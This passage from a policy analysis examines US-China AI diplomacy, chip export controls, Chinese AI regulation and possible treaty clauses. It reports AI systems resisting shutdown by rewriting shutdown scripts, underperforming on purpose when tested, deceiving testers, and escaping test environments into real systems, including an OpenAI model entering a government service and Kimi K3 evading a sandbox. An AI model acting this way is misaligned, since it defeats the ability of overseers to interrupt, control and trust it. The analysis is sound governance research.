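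American participation does not predict China's choice either. The table contains texts that both countries joined, texts that only one of them joined and texts that neither did. China signed in Paris without the United States, which shows that it does not always wait for an American signature, but signing committed it to little. The American decision would matter far more for a limit on frontier training that required major sacrifices. No case in the table tests that. The United States signed none of the listed texts after September 2024, so China's later refusals do not show whether it would have followed an American lead.

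How much a text would require of China seems to explain its choices better than any of these factors. China signed the modest call to action in The Hague but declined the more detailed blueprint in Seoul. The texts it signed at Bletchley and Paris included no inspections, whereas the September 2026 statement, which it did not join, proposed mandatory testing and a body that could verify compliance. China also designed WAICO without such duties. The A Coruña declaration is harder to explain this way. If Jin is right that it consisted largely of principles, China refused something similar to what it had accepted three years earlier. China's progress in military AI or the American refusal might explain the change.

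Twelve cases are too few to separate so many explanations, and for at least two of them, the September statement and the Paris Call, it is unclear whether China was invited. A single new case could be more informative than the whole table if it involved a text that China had helped to draft inside the UN, that the United States was ready to sign, and that limited the training of frontier models. If Beijing refused to sign such a text, it would have trouble blaming the venue or the drafters.

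## What China and the United States have agreed between themselves

Talks between just the two governments come closest to testing the argument that China mainly wants equal standing. Neither side can outvote the other, and both must approve any joint statement. China does not have to share its say with nearly 200 other states or sign a text that Europeans drafted. If the argument were right, these talks should have gone further than the summits and the UN resolutions.

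Cabinet-level officials from China and the United States have now discussed AI directly, but between November 2023 and early December 2026 the two governments announced no limits on the AI that either may build. They agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The Americans say the two countries also have an understanding about military AI.

### Geneva and Lima

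Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The talks had modest results, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper written for Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the American nuclear weapons programme.

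The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement. In their separate summaries, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Export controls were therefore part of the safety talks from the first day. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Camp and Bachman think the biggest advance came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Camp and Bachman describe it as an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems, but that goes further than what the leaders affirmed. A military could use AI to detect missiles or recommend targets and still comply with the Lima wording, as long as a person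 decided whether to fire.

The statement did not define its terms or include a way to verify compliance. It probably changed almost nothing about what either government would have done, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision. It is still the only commitment on military AI that both governments have put in writing after meeting each other.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

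When Camp and Bachman published their report in April 2025, the new Trump administration had not indicated whether it would continue the talks. They suggested putting AI on the agenda of a Trump–Xi summit, which they thought could be "a forum for symbolic announcements or a catalyst for further dialogue". The presidents discussed AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026 and agreed to a new round of talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

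The first session took place in September, during trade talks in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the trade talks, also led the AI session, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported. Officials from the two countries had discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier, but this was the first such dialogue under the trade mechanism. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

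He Lifeng and Bessent also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, so they can exchange a concession on one subject for one on another. A committee of scientists would be better at comparing safety tests, but it could not offer chip licences in exchange.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Xi's visit to Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement. The visit did produce two AI commitments. According to the White House fact sheet, the countries established an SI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange to be held by November, and agreed to set up a channel for SI incidents (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both points in a one-page statement with few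 details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry continued to call the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is minor, but it is a reason for caution when only the American side reports what Xi accepted.

In its fact sheet, Washington also endorsed a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Xinhua reported that Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry repeated the phrase two days later. The Chinese word for reciprocity, *duideng*, can also mean equal standing, so Beijing can present the phrase at home as American recognition of China as an equal. Guo promised to continue talks through the dialogue and repeated that the UN should have the central role, but he did not offer any limit on AI in return for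 the recognition.

The incident channel is the more practical of the two commitments, but public statements leave out most of the details it would need to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in them on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared the channel with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. Like the Tsinghua security centre, he worries that one side could misread a malfunction.

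It may be hard to decide which AI incidents require one government to warn the other. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that holds health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records were affected. If the service had belonged to the Chinese government, it is unclear whether Washington would have owed Beijing a warning, or how quickly.

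Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue at a New York gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned neither subject.

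Testing before release is the most substantial item either government has put on the agenda. Exchanging best practices would not oblige anyone to adopt them, but each side would learn what the other tests for, which it would need to know before accepting the other's test results. In the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) likewise proposed that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system.

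### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump was less specific, telling NBC that both of them thought guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. In Washington the next day he said, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us."

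KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The promise was still a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reported that he told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". On the same trip he said the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation". He may find rules made by two presidents more acceptable than rules made by the UN, which would make his views consistent.

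Bessent made the more specific claim. On 20 November he told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which is narrower because it covers only large actions rather than any military decision. VOA pointed out that neither formulation appeared in any written statement after the talks.

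Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff (2026). Xi's wording is broader than Bessent's version because it covers civilian AI, but weaker because it sets no rule for armies. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's readout did not mention specific limits on military systems.

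Xi may have accepted the military principle in private, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish it. This is quite plausible, because he had accepted the nuclear version in Lima and a Chinese arms control official had called in February for human control of weapon systems. Or Xi may have made a general remark about human control that Bessent reported as something more definite. Either way, the United States could not hold China to the principle, because no Chinese official is on record accepting it in Shenzhen.

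Even as Bessent worded it, the principle leaves armies a great deal of room. It could mean that a human approves a whole operation in advance or that a human confirms every strike, and Washington has not said which, according to Centrum.cz. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Seven weeks before Shenzhen, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drones, and the administration evidently sees no conflict between the command and the pledge.

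### The meeting due in November

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. When a reporter asked in October about the date and how senior the officials would be, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to another Chinese department, Wallstreetcn reported. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) later gave the date as 27 November and said that officials were preparing the meeting within the trade mechanism. Neither government seems to have published an account of the meeting by 5 December.

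The governments could argue that the Shenzhen summit met the deadline. The Korea Times had interpreted the September fact sheet as referring to that summit. But five days after the presidents met, Caixin was still describing the dialogue as due in November.

Other talks between the two countries left a clearer public record. A farm trade group under their new Board of Trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry published a short account the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The presidents had agreed to create the board at the May summit that also restarted the AI talks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that military officials held two rounds of working-level talks in November, on crisis communications and on unsafe encounters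 at sea.

A general breakdown in relations therefore cannot explain the silence about AI. The delay may have an ordinary cause, such as preparation or scheduling. A memorandum on preventing military accidents, which Beijing announced in September, has also moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it. Similar disagreement could be delaying the AI dialogue, in which case Chinese officials would be waiting for Washington.

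### New restrictions in the same weeks

On 15 November, four days before Shenzhen, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They signed it at a meeting of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, as Sean Tseng reported for The Epoch Times. The declaration commits them to protect the goods, software and knowledge behind AI supply chains, as well as ports, energy systems and communications networks. They also promised to cooperate in enforcing each other's rules against "undue access, influence, or control".

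The declaration refers to "hostile actors" who might steal or acquire technology and so gain a military advantage or economic leverage, but it does not name China. Mao gave her warning against exclusive groups in AI the next day, in answer to a question about the declaration. When a reporter asked whether China would raise it with Trump, she said only that the two sides were in communication about the meeting.

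The US Commerce Department released a new chip rule at about the same time. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American AI chips have been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad that have them. The rule aims to stop companies headquartered in China from doing this, so it may matter more to Chinese developers than the declaration does.

China's commerce ministry attacked the rule on 1 December, calling its limits on overseas computing power an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. Among other complaints about American policy, the ministry also objected to sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. But Beijing did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting or publicly withdraw from the AI dialogue. It may value the dialogue for its own sake, or may have been protecting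 the trade truce, which the presidents had extended by two months in September.

The chip rule exposes a weakness in the equal-seat argument. Bessent and He have the same standing in the dialogue, but the dialogue has no announced authority over export controls. Washington could tighten them on its own just before a summit, as Beijing can tighten its controls on rare earths. An equal seat would be worth much more to China if the United States had to negotiate changes to its chip rules in the dialogue.

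### Chip controls as a price

No Chinese official has publicly offered to limit AI in return for chips, but Chinese officials keep raising the two subjects together. On 13 November Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors in Beijing that the countries should cooperate more on AI and technology and stop treating so much as a matter of security or politics, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). If Washington proposed a limit on training, China's negotiators would very likely ask for relief from chip controls.

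The United States has traded export controls before. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reported that after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the United States postponed for a year a rule that would have covered affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. In exchange, China paused new controls on rare earths, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025). Washington is evidently willing to bargain over these rules when China has something it needs. But as long as China can get relief by offering access to minerals, it has less reason to offer limits on AI.

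American officials also see the controls as a way to keep their lead. Bessent told CNBC, "We must stay ahead." Trump says he wants to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, though he said China would then make its own. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured sales, and KJZZ describes Bessent as more hawkish. Bessent, who is in charge of the American side of the AI dialogue, may therefore be among the officials least inclined to offer chips in it.

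The worked example from bargaining theory shows why both governments care so much about chip controls: easing them modestly could be enough to get the laggard to agree. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the laggard narrowly refused a treaty that froze the gap, because it needed 0.32 and would have got 0.3. If the treaty also eased chip controls enough to move 0.1 from the leader to the laggard, the laggard would get 0.4 and accept. The leader would keep 1.6, well above the 1.28 it needs.

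Tighter controls could have the same effect without any relief. Suppose they raised the leader's chance of winning the race from 80% to 90%. The leader would then need 1.44 and the laggard only 0.16, so both would accept the frozen gap. This is a reasonable argument for using controls as leverage, but the leader would also demand more, which would put it further from accepting an equal treaty worth 1 to each side. The calculation also assumes that China would not respond by building its own chips faster or restricting rare earths.

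The order of concessions matters too. If the United States eased its controls first and its chance of winning fell to 70%, China would expect 0.48 from racing and would refuse the treaty, worth 0.4, that it had been ready to sign. Washington therefore has reason to want limits before it grants relief from the controls, while Beijing has reason to want the relief first, because an American president could restore the controls once Chinese developers had stopped. Moving at the same time would solve this only if each side could check the other's steps.

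Some Americans want a bigger lead before they will consider slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, says several people in Washington told her that stricter controls would put the United States far enough ahead to be comfortable with a slower pace. When she asked how far would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the demand comes more from anxiety about China than from measurements of the gap. If she is right, Washington may never feel safe enough to ease the controls, however large its lead, and would then have little to offer Beijing.

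Looser US chip export controls may also be becoming less valuable to China. Bessent said Chinese companies have placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Permission to buy older chips would therefore be a weak incentive to join a treaty. Access to the newest chips would be a stronger one, but if China had accepted a strict cap on training, it could not use them to build larger models. It would still want them to run models across its economy, and the United States might accept that use if inspectors could confirm it.

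### Whether small steps lead to a treaty

Supporters of the talks see them as groundwork for something stronger. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's working groups and crisis mechanisms could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Kelly and colleagues at the US-based Institute for Security and Technology want the two governments to make a habit of talking before an AI crisis. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks they could start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder this.

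The Cold War gives this view some support. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial nuclear test ban that August. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in October 1962, and that fear may have done more than the hotline to bring about the test ban. China and the United States have not yet had a comparable scare over AI.

A sceptic would reply that the leaders have agreed only to things that require them to give up nothing. Bessent came close to saying this when he told CNBC that the human-control principle had "nothing to do with competition". The channel does not oblige either country to stop anything, and the guardrails have no content. Meanwhile, Washington has tightened its chip rules at real cost to both countries' companies, which is better evidence of priorities than a friendly summit.

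The sceptic is right that the steps so far have required little of either government, but first steps would probably require little even if they were leading to a treaty. If they are building trust, later steps should require more or bind the governments more firmly. The pledge on military AI is mixed evidence of this. If Bessent's account is accurate, it grew from covering nuclear decisions in Lima to covering all major military actions in Shenzhen. However, only American officials have described the Shenzhen version, while both governments put the Lima one in writing.

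China has joined talks each time it was offered equal standing, which suggests that equal standing is enough to bring it to talks. Those talks did not cover a cap, so it is still unclear whether equal standing would be enough for China to accept one. The chip dispute suggests that Beijing would want more.

The incident channel could provide better evidence of both governments' intentions, because warning a rival about a failure in one's own model is embarrassing and may reveal what the model can do. Former American officials told Chow that AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and Chinese security officials presumably know this. Either government would therefore be accepting embarrassment and a security risk if it promptly warned the other about a model from its own country. Silence would be hard to interpret until the two sides agree on what they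 have to report.

Some Chinese experts who oppose a slowdown might support such a duty. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, rejected American executives' latest calls to slow AI development, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development came first but accepted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. China and the United States might agree on such rules well before they agree on a ceiling for training.

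## What Chinese rules and companies already do

The codification argument assumes that Chinese companies already follow rules worth putting in a treaty, and they do follow many. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a Chinese company has to test it, register it and give the regulator access to it. The company also has to label the chatbot's output and report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But no Chinese law limits how large a model a company may train, or requires it to check whether the model could escape human control.

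### How the 2023 draft changed

The LessWrong commenter who first made the argument was looking at draft rules from April 2023. That July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued a final version without the draft's strictest demands. These rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August.

The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, which is close to impossible for text collected from a large part of the internet. The final Measures only require them to take effective steps to improve the data in those respects. The agencies also softened the requirements for output. Under the draft, generated content had to be true and accurate, and a company whose model produced forbidden content had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence.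 The final Measures require effective steps to make output more accurate and set no fixed deadline for retraining.

The draft made a company responsible, as the producer, for whatever its model generated. The Measures keep that responsibility but narrow it by tying it to existing Chinese law on online content, so a company mainly has to fear punishment for content the state forbids. That gives it a strong reason to filter its model's answers, but very little of the deterrent the commenter had hoped for against building a more powerful model.

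The Measures also exempt companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This may be the most important change for a treaty about frontier models, because a Chinese laboratory can train a model of any size and use it for its own research without coming under the Measures.

The commenter was right that Chinese rules could delay new models, but only for about a year. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, recalled in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China's Mythos Moment* that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while officials wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. Those approvals were essentially licences, but they have since become more like registration. Sheehan calls the present system a burden that takes companies many hours of work, though it rarely stops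 a release.

### What the law requires now

Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Ng works for Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that studies AI safety. Foreign readers often quote the non-binding layers as if they were law.

Registration is part of the hard layer. A company runs many tests on a new model, sends the results to the CAC, and gives the regulator accounts and a software connection to run its own tests. At least in the past, the CAC has not asked for the model's weights (its parameters). According to Sheehan, companies put the overwhelming majority of their effort into political and social content, because the main purpose of registration is to make China's censorship system work for AI. The required tests do not cover a model's ability to hack.

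Since September 2025, China has also required AI-generated content to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Kevin Xu said on ChinaTalk that everyone on Douyin (the Chinese sister app of TikTok) or Xiaohongshu now knows whether AI made what they are looking at.

Companies must report incidents under general cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, central government departments have two, and other network operators, which would include most AI companies, have four, according to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter*. Companies and managers face heavier penalties if they hide or falsify a report and serious harm follows. Separate guidance from September 2025 on grading and responding to AI incidents is not binding.

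Rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, fall somewhere between the two layers. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy that requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and leaves users the final say over an agent's decisions. The officials listed "operational loss of control" among the risks, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Reuters described the policy as guidelines, and even if it is binding, a company would find it hard to violate a duty to improve. A stricter rule may follow, because China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said it would be the first in the world, according to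 Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

China still has no general AI law. Sun, the foreign ministry's AI coordinator, said in August 2026 that the government was accelerating its work on AI legislation, and Chinese experts have published their own drafts. The legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but the revision put no new binding duties on AI developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

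Evidence on enforcement is thin, but it suggests that the CAC can make companies act when it wants to. During a recent campaign against problems in AI applications, it had the developer MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code, even though the registration tests do not cover malicious code. In another case from 2025, the cyber police penalised a supplier of AI training data for processing faces and other biometric data without first assessing the privacy risks, and ordered it to fix the problem.

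Both cases concern harms to users or the public, and the MiniMax order came out of a campaign. A treaty partner would be reassured that Beijing could probably impose a new safety duty on its companies within weeks. It would worry that Beijing could probably also let the duty lapse when the campaign behind it ended, and that foreigners might not notice.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The Chinese text that most closely reflects Western fears about AI is the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a cybersecurity standards body, has published three editions under the CAC's guidance, one each September since 2024. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

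TC260 addressed loss of control in the first edition of the framework, writing that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained resources on its own, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. In the second edition, a year later, it added that such behaviour might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control one of its governance principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website then linked that principle to threats to human survival. The second edition also classified risks more finely and included a way to grade them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

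TC260 published the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026, shortly before Xi went to Washington. In the preface, the committee says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. It also says that whether the technology will "exceed human anticipation and control" is a question that "demands attention and vigilance" (in the English version quoted by MIRI). The preface describes a current trend, whereas the 2024 edition treated loss of control as something that might happen one day.

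TC260 also says that, to finish a task, a model may take permissions and outside resources that nobody gave it, deceive its testers, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions. The committee cites industry reports that some models disabled or rewrote the script meant to shut them down, others deliberately did badly once they worked out that they were being tested, and others broke out of a test environment into real systems to score better. The last case resembles an episode in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The committee concludes that such behaviour calls into question whether people can control a model, interrupt it or trust the results of its safety tests.

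An American safety researcher could have written most of that passage, but probably not the rest of the document. TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority". Among the risks to computing infrastructure, it lists countries using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. If a treaty copied the whole framework, the United States would be agreeing that its own chip policy is an AI safety risk. A commentary in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, called the clause on chips and software the most notable one, and noted that TC260's risks also include illegal content that threatens the state's ideological security. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

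Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark, and that regulators may use it when they supervise AI products. The usual process for putting the framework into practice is slow. Standards bodies turn parts of it into national standards, industry groups turn those into rules for their sector, and companies then apply them.

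Advice on agents has moved furthest toward becoming law. In another appendix, TC260 recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, having a human approve risky operations, and cancelling the agent's credentials when it is retired. China already has a standard for agent identity, and the mandatory safety standard now being drafted could turn more of this advice into law. There is no comparable sign that the warnings about self-improvement will become legal requirements.

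Official attention to loss of control seems to be growing. Late in 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The two statements come from different institutions, so the contrast may exaggerate the change.

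### What the companies do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to test their models for risks, set up safety teams and be more open about what their models can do. The commitments are voluntary and include little detail on how to check whether a company has kept them.

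The earlier pledge that Zhipu signed at the Seoul summit is easier to check, because it committed companies to publish a policy on severe risks from their frontier models. Twenty companies eventually joined. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American group that tests AI models, lists 12 companies that had published a policy by December 2025, none of them Chinese. So at least eight signatories, including Zhipu, had not published one. Nine of the 12 policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and eight set out conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

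The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that scores AI companies on safety, found the same gap when it compared eight developers late in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each published a framework for managing severe risks. The institute could find none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), so it could not assess who in those companies decides whether to release a dangerous model or who audits that decision. Among the American frameworks, Meta's did not make clear which leaders would oversee the risks, and xAI's named no oversight body.

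Z.ai did better than OpenAI on one point, notifying the authorities. It has a written policy of telling them promptly if tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk, whereas OpenAI had no written duty to notify any outside body. Z.ai also reported having 20 to 30 technical staff working on safety. So a Chinese company without a public framework may still do safety work, and it may deal with its regulator in private, as most Chinese compliance works that way. But private assurances to the CAC would do little for a treaty unless the CAC shared them.

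The evidence on testing for dangerous capabilities is patchy. A safety benchmark from CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, covers topics such as a model's "appeal for power". But the newsletter ChinAI pointed out that the benchmark's update for early 2025 reported only how often models made things up. All 15 models did so more than 10% of the time. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

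In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and that Moonshot had curbed the offensive hacking abilities of its Kimi models. Concordia's own monitoring is less encouraging. It found that safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold.

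Foreign governments have published some of the most useful tests of Chinese models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cites a joint American and British analysis that found the best Chinese models well behind the best American ones at offensive hacking. The analysis also found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop the model from attempting such operations. In August, Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, which is one of the things TC260 warned about.

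### Four clauses a treaty could copy

If negotiators took the codification argument literally and searched Chinese practice for treaty clauses, four candidates would stand out. They differ considerably in how much they would require of each side.

| Clause | Chinese law | Chinese companies | Change for US companies | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI output | Requires it | Do it on the big social apps | A legal duty where much marking is voluntary | Generate content and look for the label |
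| Test and register before release | Requires it for public services, mostly for political content | Do it | Voluntary testing would become compulsory | Compare the register with models on the market and retest some |
| Report incidents | Requires it for cybersecurity incidents, to Chinese authorities | Must report at home, but have no duty to report abroad | Faster reports, with some going to a foreign government | Search for incidents that nobody reported |
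| Test for loss of control | Does not require it | Publish little | Small for those that already test | Give outside testers access to unreleased models |

Labelling would be the easiest clause to agree on. Chinese companies would not have to do anything new. American companies have the technology, since Google and OpenAI already put hidden marks in some of the images their models make. However, a broad legal duty to label might face free-speech challenges in American courts. Anyone with an account on an AI service can check whether it complies.

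The labelling clause would also do very little to prevent a catastrophe, because telling people that AI made a video doesn't make the AI safer. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers can leave the label out, and they are the most likely to have a reason to. A labelling treaty would also require China to change almost nothing about what it already does.

**Testing and registration** looks more promising, because China already has a system for it. A company knows which office to write to, and the office has accounts on every registered model. Sheehan thinks this leaves China about as well prepared as a country can be for models that can carry out serious cyberattacks. The American system has been far more improvised. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, described it in 2026 as a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime", and Sheehan said officials kept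 asking who was in charge. Some American companies might prefer a fixed procedure, even one that a treaty imposed.

But a treaty would need different tests from the ones China uses now. It could hardly make OpenAI test its models against Chinese censorship rules, and tests for hacking or biological weapons would be new in Chinese registration. Sheehan expects the CAC to add hacking tests when a Chinese model reaches the level of Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws alarmed Washington. A co-founder of Z.ai has promised such a model by the end of 2026, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expects one in February 2027. If Beijing does add the tests, a treaty that required them would codify what China already does, so negotiators who waited six months might no longer need to ask for the concession.

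Checking compliance with this clause means checking the quality of the tests as well as whether they took place. In the state media report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, 2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and hidden flaws in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safety guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described an approach in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

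A treaty could use all three parts, but Washington would want some verifiers whom Beijing did not choose. Chinese companies' practice of publishing their weights would help, since American testers can download a model like Kimi K3 and repeat the tests without permission. Chinese testers cannot do this with closed American models, so Beijing could fairly ask for the kind of account access that its own companies give the CAC. American companies would probably resist giving it before release.

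**Incident reporting** is where Chinese law is strictest on paper, with a four-hour deadline. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, normally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the Chinese rules cover cybersecurity incidents, so a model that broke into someone's server would presumably count, while one that deceived its testers inside the laboratory and did no damage probably would not. China and the United States could start from China's guidance on grading AI incidents when they define an incident for the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on.

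The larger difficulty is that a Chinese company has to report to its own government, which has no duty to tell anyone else. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China doubts that it would. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* summarizes her argument that China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would respond to a major AI incident by shutting others out instead of sharing what happened. This precedent is discouraging, though a single case from a different field cannot settle the matter. An international reporting clause would thus require something new of Beijing, even though the domestic rule looks almost identical. The clause would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to find an incident before they could show that a government had concealed it.

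**Testing for loss of control** is the clause that matters most for the danger that motivates treaties, but Chinese law does not require it. Developers of agents have to improve their ability to detect and stop bad behaviour, and TC260 describes in detail what a test should look for, but developers do not have to run the test before training a stronger model or releasing it.

American companies are further along. OpenAI's policy covers AI that improves itself, Google DeepMind's covers models whose aims differ from their developers', and xAI's explicitly covers loss of control. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. A treaty clause based on these practices would codify American rules and leave Chinese companies with most of the catching up, which would put Beijing in the position that the original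 argument assigned to Washington.

Verification would be very hard for both countries. As TC260 observed, a model may do badly on purpose when it recognises a test, so a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety. Testers would also need access to models before release, since a company that uses AI to speed up its own research may keep its most capable system to itself. Neither government has offered foreigners such access. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this, although its standards let developers hire outside assessors.

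Clauses further down the table are more useful against catastrophe but less like what Chinese companies already do. Downs and colleagues would have predicted roughly this pattern, and it is the main weakness of the codification argument.

### Leaving out the censorship

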